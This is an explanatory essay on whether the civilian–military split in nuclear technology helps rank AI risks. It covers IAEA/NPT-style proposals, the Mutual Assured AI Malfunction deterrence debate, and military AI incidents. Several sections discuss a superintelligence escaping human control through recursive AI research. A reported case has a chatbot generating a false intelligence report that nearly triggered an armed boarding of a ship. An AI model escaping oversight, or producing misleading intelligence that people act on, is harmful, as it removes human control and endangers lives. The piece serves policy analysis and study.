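# Nuclear technology as a guide to ranking and governing AI risks

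## How nuclear technology divides into civilian and military, and why AI is compared with it

Nuclear technology uses the energy and radiation that atomic nuclei release. Its civilian branch produces electricity and serves medicine and research, and its military branch consists mainly of weapons. Most people rank the weapons as far more dangerous than the power stations. The civilian–military line is the division between peaceful and weapons uses, whether in law, in material or in practice.

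Artificial intelligence (AI) also has civilian and military uses, and people have often compared it with nuclear technology since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) collects some prominent examples. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the commission that regulates American nuclear power plants. Musk was comparing AI with weapons and Altman was comparing it with power plants, and a rule that suits one may make little sense for the other. Whether the civilian–military distinction can help rank AI risks therefore depends on what it separates in the nuclear case.

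### Fission and enrichment

Civilian and military nuclear technology both use fission. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits into two smaller ones and gives off heat, radiation and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split neighbouring nuclei, which the IAEA's *What is Nuclear Energy?* describes as a chain reaction that builds up in a fraction of a second. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain this reaction is called fissile material. In a power station, the reaction runs at a controlled rate, and its heat makes steam that turns a turbine.

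Only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can keep a chain reaction going, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In the usual method, outlined in the IAEA's *What is Uranium?* (2023), a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in fast cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, the lighter uranium-235 stays near the centre, and the operators draw off the richer gas and spin it again. The approximate enrichment levels below come from the IAEA and WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026).

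| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.72% | Canada's CANDU power reactors |
| Low-enriched, reactor grade | up to 5% | Most power reactors |
| Low-enriched, upper range | 5% to just under 20% | Research reactors |
| Highly enriched | 20% and above | Submarine reactors, some research reactors, weapons |
| Weapons-grade | above 90% | Bombs, some research and medical work |

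Reactor fuel, at about 5 per cent uranium-235, is much closer to weapons-grade uranium, at about 90 per cent, than the percentages make it look. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. To raise that share to 5 per cent, a plant has to remove roughly 860 of the uranium-238 atoms. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 130 more. (A real plant also loses some uranium-235 on the way.) Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security specialist, told WTOP that the early stages take the most labour because there is so much uranium-238 to remove.

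There is no abrupt change at 20 per cent either, where uranium starts to be called "highly enriched". A bomb needs less uranium as the enrichment level rises. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, estimates that a first-generation weapon needs about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

Plutonium is a second route to a bomb. It forms in reactors when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A state that wants the plutonium must chemically separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

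### Why a reactor cannot explode like a bomb

A bomb must release as much energy as possible in an instant, while a reactor must release heat steadily for years. Fuel accounts for part of the difference. Commercial reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use uranium enriched above 90 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023). The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Mythbusters* page adds that the natural uranium in a CANDU reactor is not bomb material.

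The other part is speed. Meneley (2000), in *A Reactor Cannot Explode Like a Nuclear Bomb*, explains that a bomb's fissile material has to stay in separate pieces until the moment of use. If the pieces come together slowly, they melt and fall apart, and the fission stops without an explosion. A bomb therefore uses a chemical explosive to drive them together quickly. They then hold their shape for a few millionths of a second, during which the bomb releases all its nuclear energy. A power reactor contains nothing that could drive fissile material together this way.

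Meneley, an engineer at the company behind the CANDU design, then describes the worst accident he can devise for that reactor. A large cooling pipe breaks and both emergency shutdown systems fail. The power climbs, some of the fuel melts and mixes with the surrounding water, and the water flashes into steam, which stops the chain reaction. The resulting steam explosion is far weaker than a chemical one. Molten aluminium in water typically produces a shock wave of 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, while a solid chemical explosive produces 100,000 to 200,000.

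A weak blast can still break open a reactor and release radioactive material, as happened at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission reproduces a table of fatal energy accidents from 1969 to 2000 that lists one reactor accident, with 31 direct deaths, and 11 hydroelectric dam accidents, with 29,938 deaths. The reactor figure is too low because it leaves out deaths from cancers that radiation causes years later, but specialists still dispute how many there are.

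### What the two branches share

The civilian and military nuclear programmes both grew out of a reactor under a Chicago football stadium, where the physicist Enrico Fermi and colleagues ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. They still share much of their equipment. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or weapons uranium, and the same engineers can run it for either purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American government study of 1946 on international control, described peaceful and weapons development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

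Civilian and military nuclear technology still overlap. American warheads need tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half every 12.3 years, so the government has to keep replacing it. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA sets record for tritium extractions* (2026) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, irradiates special rods in its reactors and a government plant then extracts the tritium for weapons.

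Because civilian and military nuclear technology share so much of their physics, states have drawn much of the line between them by agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sets safety standards. It also uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

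The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, and 191 states have joined it, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NPT tutorial* explains that members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. The treaty also recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Safeguards are one form of verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check that the others keep it.

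### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of mental work.

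Writers most often compare uranium to compute. Klyman and Piliero doubt the comparison between nuclear technology and AI in most other respects, but they agree that a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium much as an advanced model requires advanced chips, and that few actors have large amounts of either. They also point to a large difference, which is that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity, while nuclear weapons are a single kind of device.

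### Purpose, size and cause

The judgement that weapons are worse than power stations runs together three separate divisions.

Civilian and military nuclear technology differ in purpose. Armed forces hold the weapons, while utilities and hospitals run the civilian equipment. They also differ in how much harm they can do. On 6 August 1945 one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb, whereas the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier had taken more than 300 aircraft. A reactor accident can kill people and empty a region, but it has limits that a nuclear war does not. The cause of the harm differs too. Weapons do damage because somebody decides to use them, while reactors do damage because something breaks or an operator makes a mistake.

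The cause of a harm affects how its risk can be estimated, as well as who is to blame. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by combining the rates of the part failures and other events that could lead to it, a technique called probabilistic risk assessment. If each of two independent shutdown systems failed once in a thousand demands, both would fail together about once in a million. Meneley puts the chance that both of a CANDU reactor's shutdown systems fail after a pipe break at below one in a million. The technique can't be applied in the same way to a government's decision to go to war, because nobody has comparable rates for such decisions.

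In nuclear technology the three divisions roughly coincide. Someone who knows that a device is a weapon can usually guess that its worst harm would be catastrophic and deliberate. One exception is a submarine's reactor, which is military in purpose but whose typical danger is an accident of limited size. Nuclear war could also start by mistake. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in a paper that accompanies the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), traces the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis largely to misperception and poor communication. Still, for most nuclear equipment, a regulator can learn most of what matters from a single label.

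The claim that AI is like nuclear technology can be about any one of the three without implying the other two.

The military purpose of an AI system may not be enough to show how much harm it could do or what would cause that harm, which matters for any claim that military AI needs far stricter rules than civilian AI. In February 2026 the Federation, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, gathered more than 60 specialists to discuss military uses such as software that reads sensor data to warn of a missile attack. They sorted the ways AI could enter nuclear forces into eight groups, from maintenance to advice for a president, and judged that the risks varied greatly among them. Support for research looked less risky, while the risks of support for launch decisions were potentially extreme. One of their worries about AI in early warning was accidental error, which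 suggests that harm from a military system need not come from its intended use.

Claims about the size of the harm concern a different kind of system, such as a superintelligence that escapes human control. This kind of outcome was behind the 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists named extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A private company might well build such a system as a commercial product, without intending the harm. The system would then resemble a nuclear power station in its purpose and in the cause of the harm, but the harm would be on the scale of a nuclear arsenal's or worse.

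An AI model could cause harm through deliberate misuse or by accident, even if the model and its weights were identical in both cases. Klyman and Piliero observe that a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. That harm would be deliberate, as with a weapon, even though the product has a peaceful purpose. If a laboratory instead followed a mistaken instruction from the model and released a toxic gas, the better comparison would be a reactor accident.

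The ranking is further complicated because a hazard's size is not the same as its risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, and its risk depends on both how likely and how large that harm is. Someone who says that a superintelligence could do as much damage as a nuclear war is comparing only the size of the two hazards, not their probability.

### What researchers have compared

The research literature is as varied as the public remarks. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University in Sweden reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, theory or institutions for lessons about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". The review included works that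 drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and whose main aim was insight into AI risks or governance. Hatz found some more in the reference lists of the chosen works.

Hatz left out works that mentioned the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works that argued for extending existing international law to particular AI applications, such as AI-enabled weapons or military decision support. These choices suit a review of lessons, but they would probably have excluded a short article that dismissed the comparison, so the 43 works are not a representative sample of expert opinion on whether the comparison holds. The last exclusion also removes part of the writing on military AI, where the division by purpose matters most.

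The works fall into four problem areas. Those on early development and governance cover the years around the first bomb, particularly from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first test in 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and some tried to prevent or control it. Grace (2015), for instance, examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best.

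Researchers in international security and strategy borrow the concepts of deterrence and the arms race. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined features of arms races and patent races in a model of technological competition and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

A third body of work, on international institutions and agreements, is modeled on the IAEA and the arms control treaties and focuses mainly on verification. The fourth, on domestic safety regulation, is relatively new. It examines how governments oversee nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines, and how they assign liability and investigate accidents. Hatz calls the researchers in this group "quite optimistic" about adapting proven methods to AI.

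The areas focus on different parts of the three divisions. The historical and strategic studies mostly concern catastrophic harm and rivalry between states, while the regulatory studies mostly concern accidents. The IAEA, whose inspectors monitor the boundary between civilian and military purposes, appears mainly in the institutional studies. Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is "not monolithic" and argues that it is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ.

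Four positions on comparing AI with nuclear technology recur in the wider debate. Some people put the most advanced AI in the same class as nuclear weapons, mainly because of hypothetical harm (damage that people argue AI could cause but that has not happened). Opponents of this view would put military uses and present harm (damage from AI that is already on record) first. A third group takes the nuclear power station as its model and would have developers produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A fourth group, including Klyman and Piliero, thinks the comparison misleads more than it helps, because AI is too widespread, too easy to copy and too general in its uses for nuclear rules to fit.

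## The case for ranking advanced AI with nuclear weapons

People who rank the most advanced AI with nuclear weapons are comparing the worst harm that each could do. They do not have to claim that AI is a weapon, and some of them worry most about commercial products. In its strongest form their argument has four premises:

1. The possible harm is global. A superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger people everywhere, and so might a government that used one to overpower every other state.
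2. The harm may be irreversible. Nobody could recover from extinction, and a state that had disarmed all its rivals could keep them disarmed.
3. Rivals are racing. Companies and governments that fear somebody else will build superintelligence first have a reason to neglect safety and keep going.
4. Waiting for proof may be too late. The first clear evidence that a system is catastrophically dangerous could be the catastrophe.

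If all four are true, governments would have to restrict superintelligence before it did any harm of this kind, rather than correct it after the first accidents. They take a similar approach to nuclear weapons when they try to stop more states from acquiring them.

### How well the premises hold up

The first two premises cover different disasters, one of which is domination by a single state. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even be able to destroy their nuclear forces without retaliation.

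That would take a large lead, and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives reasons to doubt that any country will have one. In April 2025, when they wrote it, China was about six months behind the United States, and they thought China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that armed forces can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that even a largely successful attack could leave dozens of warheads for a counterattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could grow very quickly once AI systems did AI research by themselves.

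The other disaster, loss of control, could happen whether or not anyone has a lead in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's observation that less intelligent things have rarely controlled more intelligent ones. This is a reason for concern, but it is little help in estimating how likely the disaster is, and published estimates differ enormously.

The third premise is partly about what kind of race this is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so only an outside penalty can stop them. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other did too, and races only because it expects the other to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, among others, with moving the debate towards the trust dilemma. They argue that a race raises everyone's risk of war and of losing control,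 so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. If they are right, the race is real, but governments could stop it by sufficiently assuring each other that they will hold back. A government will be hard to reassure if it dreads a "safe loss", in which its rival wins and nobody loses control, nearly as much as catastrophe.

Nuclear history gives the fourth premise less support than one might expect. Governments created the IAEA and the NPT only after Hiroshima had shown what a bomb could do. Supporters of the AI comparison want governments to act before any such demonstration, arguing that a superintelligence might not leave anyone to learn from the first failure. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes the more modest point that people often find out what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A regulator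 who waits for harm will then always be late, even if the harm falls short of extinction.

### The 2023 statement and what followed

The best-known expression of this view is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

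The sentence contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. The signatures are good evidence that prominent experts took the danger seriously, but not that they thought extinction from AI was as likely as nuclear war.

The companies have kept building more capable systems. Amodei has since written that AI systems will help make smarter ones, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Altman has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja cite both remarks as evidence that most frontier companies plan to automate AI research, and they consider such automation a plausible way to lose control of a superintelligence.

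The company heads' conduct is what one would expect if the third premise is true, because someone who thinks a rival will build the system anyway may prefer to build it first. A sceptic could also conclude from their conduct that they never believed the warning they signed.

On 16 September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for United Nations Secretary-General, also called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. She was speaking to the news agency AFP, and the Lithuanian news site Lrytas carried her remarks in *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). A-Baki thought that a third world war was close and that AI would make it more dangerous than nuclear weapons alone would. She wanted the United States and China to cooperate on AI instead of competing.

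A-Baki, one of eight candidates, named no treaty or inspectorate as a model in the remarks that Lrytas reported. Her main example was the use of AI in a world war, whereas the 2023 signatories did not limit their warning to military AI. On the same day, António Guterres, the current Secretary-General, warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026).

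### Why civilian AI could be the main hazard

Some supporters of this position think the most dangerous AI is the kind that companies are building to sell. The clearest statement of the argument is *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The supplement argues that private companies build nuclear power stations, which are a quite different technology from bombs. If companies were competing to build larger and larger bombs, with huge investment and the best engineers, the risk of nuclear war would be much greater. Investors also don’t spend tens of billions of dollars on developing more dangerous viruses. In AI, according to the supplement, that kind of money and talent goes directly into building the dangerous technology.

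The supplement then describes a thought experiment in which nuclear power stations become more profitable as their uranium becomes more enriched, but at some unknown level of enrichment they would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. In this scenario, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, and each says it would rather take part than watch.

The thought experiment captures a real difference in incentives. The owners of power reactors have no use for weapons-grade fuel, so commercial demand stops far below the enrichment needed for a bomb, even without regulation. An AI company can usually find customers for a more capable model, so it has a commercial incentive to build the most capable system it can.

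The thought experiment assumes a fatal threshold, but the two sides disagree about whether AI has one. If AI became dangerous gradually, developers might see smaller accidents first and learn from them, as reactor operators have.

If advanced AI should be ranked with nuclear weapons, the distinction between civilian and military AI matters little. A strict rule for military AI would cover a simple program for scheduling army trucks but not the laboratories that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. A rule based on a model's capabilities, or on the amount of compute used to train it, would apply regardless of the customer.

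### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

OpenAI proposed a rule of this kind eight days before the 2023 statement. Altman and two of the company's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. This authority would cover projects above a certain level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. Companies could build models below that level without this oversight.

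Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes a fuller version with two linked institutions. One of them, an International AI Agency, would have the same two tasks as the IAEA, promoting access to the technology and checking that states and companies follow the rules. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would start by testing frontier models together. Later it would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

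The second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would be the counterpart of the NPT, with members accepting regulation in order to keep their supply of chips. Only states whose AI regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. A registry would give each chip an identity number, and auditors would randomly check who held the chips.

Belfield thinks chips are a promising target for controls because few companies make them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which states coordinate nuclear export rules, controls goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Training is also becoming harder to hide as its electricity use grows. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people.

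The plan relies on frontier models continuing to need enormous concentrations of compute. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites. A bomb-maker has no comparable way to avoid needing fissile material.

The two agreements also differ in what they forbid. The NPT bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, while Belfield's agreement would allow frontier AI under supervision. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies build this AI in a joint project. This would not reassure someone who believes the enrichment story, because even a well-supervised project could cross the fatal threshold.

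### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Neither institution settles what other states should do about a government that refuses to join. In *TIME* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". David Abecassis quotes the passage in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

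*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It proposes a form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), that could begin without a treaty. States would deter each other from building superintelligence alone by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close.

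The United States and China are the main parties. If an American project seemed likely to succeed, China would expect the United States either to control the system and be able to dominate China, or to lose control of it and put everyone in danger. An American promise to use the system peacefully would not help much, since nobody could enforce it afterwards. China therefore has a reason to threaten the project before it succeeds, and the United States has the same reason to threaten a Chinese one.

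The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing this. Research in which AI only assists people would not count.

A state that detected a recursion could start with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this sequence an escalation ladder, and each step gives the other side a chance to back down.

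The threat is plausible because large AI projects are hard to protect. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM should restrain governments because a government that raced ahead could expect its rivals to wreck the project, and it would then lose its investment and risk a war. It might prefer to go more slowly and let the others see what it was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections, and that inspections will make an enforceable agreement possible. In the meantime, they want states to discuss openly what would provoke an attack, and they advise against fortifying data centres in ways that rivals could see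 as a drastic escalation.

### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the two kinds of deterrence work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What it should prevent | A nuclear attack | One state building superintelligence alone |
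| Response | Nuclear retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| Cost to the state that goes ahead | Destruction of the country | Loss or delay of the project, perhaps war |
| How others find out | They can see missiles coming | Spying, or inspections if states agree to them |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Uncertain |
| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until a more stable arrangement replaces it |

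Some simple algebra shows why the AI version has to rely on sabotage in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. The attack costs *I*. With probability π it destroys the enemy's arsenal and brings a gain of *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. If waiting is safe and worth about zero, the state has a reason to attack only when the gain is larger than

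*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose the attacker loses 1 unit by launching the attack and would lose another 100 if the enemy retaliated. For the attack to be worthwhile, the gain from success has to exceed 102 if the chance of disarming the enemy is even, and 10,000 if it is one in a hundred. Submarines and other weapons that can survive an attack keep this chance, π, close to zero, so striking first makes no sense.

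In the same model, the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, has no second strike. If the winner can control its system, the loser can no longer resist, and if it can't, both are ruined. Waiting is therefore no longer safe, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that the threat should come before the project succeeds. The lack of a second strike also gives the threatened government a strong reason to continue, because stopping could leave it at the mercy of a rival that did not stop.

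### Objections to the deterrence argument

Unlike a nuclear attack, progress in AI can be ambiguous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war. MIRI adds that an AI's abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so ordinary commercial work leads towards the trigger. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see enough of each other's progress.

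Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. States are supposed to get other states to accept inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to notice it and respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a recursion could take place inside a data centre that looked unchanged from outside. That uncertainty about whether the act has happened is a bigger problem than vagueness about what would bring a response.

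Sabotage may also achieve too little, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, note that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason not to try.

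Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, which would slow it down, and other states could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. This is reasonable, but it is a smaller claim than saying that MAIM works like nuclear deterrence, which makes the forbidden act pointless.

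The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

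Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this danger comes from the race itself. States would be tempted to attack a rival's project even if no one had written about MAIM, and agreed steps and regular talks make a rash attack less likely. This reply works if governments already believe that superintelligence would bring world domination. If they don't, a campaign to persuade them could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage.

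Delaney puts rough numbers on these doubts. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a plan with three fairly plausible steps can still be more likely to fail than succeed.

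Some researchers at RAND would drop the threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint combined with resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, but focuses on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Frelinger and Mueller would make a country's AI industry better able to withstand disruption, which is close to the opposite of leaving data centres exposed.

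Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could see these more easily than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and they would have more time to act. Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since the same chips and data centres also serve ordinary customers.

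## The case for putting military uses and present harms first

There are two separate arguments against putting superintelligence at the top of a list of AI dangers. The first is that military AI is more dangerous, just as nuclear weapons are worse than power stations, and that the systems armed forces already have could help start a war. The second is that governments should deal with present harm before hypothetical harm. Its supporters mostly use "present harm" to mean harm to civilians in ordinary life. People often make both arguments at once, but they can conflict. A nuclear war that AI helped to start is still hypothetical, so anyone who always put present harm first would have to rank it below false accusations of welfare fraud, which have already happened.

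### How existing AI could help start a war

The argument about military AI needs fewer assumptions than the one about superintelligence. Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, so an AI system could lead to millions of deaths by contributing to one bad decision, without having to invent a way to kill on that scale. Warning software could report an attack that was not happening. Targeting software could direct a conventional strike at the wrong place in a war between nuclear powers, and software that summarises events for commanders could mislead them about what the enemy was doing.

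Targeting mistakes are already on record. During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting system, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career over two decades. If so, AI sped up the choice of targets at a time when the military had fewer specialists to check them. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports a similar worry from critics at a Washington hearing.

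American commanders answer that people will still make the final decision to strike, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. How much protection this gives depends on what those people know and how long they have to think.

### The Chinese ship incident

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) complains that politicians and journalists are fixated on rogue AI while few ask about the Defense Department. Biddle's main example is a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) had broken that story for CNN ten days earlier, on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

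*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Its familiar format apparently made it look like any other report.

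The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were planning to board it, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

Several details are still uncertain. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, points out that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, although a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Schuler writes that the analyst produced the false report and officials discovered the error,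 whereas The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report. A Defense Department official told Ornedo's paper, the Daily Beast, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The later articles all rely on CNN's four sources, so they are not independent confirmation.

One of those sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle goes further, saying the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the Americans to board the ship, China to respond with force, and the fighting to grow into a nuclear war.

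An earlier case suggests some caution about this. In 1993 American intelligence, without using AI, wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship called the *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. The incident caused a diplomatic quarrel but no fighting. But China had agreed to that inspection, while in 2026 the United States was preparing an armed boarding during a war.

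The incident is better evidence about human supervision than about the chance of a nuclear war. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses it to question the common view that AI in war is safe as long as there is a "human in the loop". People were involved at every stage. One asked the question and sent out the answer, and others read the report and planned an operation around it. People also stopped the operation, so oversight did work in the end, but only after aircraft had taken off.

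Part of the problem was organisational. CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying their output. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) quotes the author Anthony King, who complains that much of the writing on military AI treats it as a technology and ignores the organisation around it. A better chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but requiring someone to check the original evidence before an operation would catch analysts' mistakes as well as the chatbot's.

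### How leaders could misjudge accurate information

The ship report was false, but accurate information can be dangerous too. Slovic and Lin (2026) make this point, the more original part of their argument, in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin is a security researcher at Stanford University. They think today's AI could lead to nuclear war by worsening ordinary weaknesses in human judgement.

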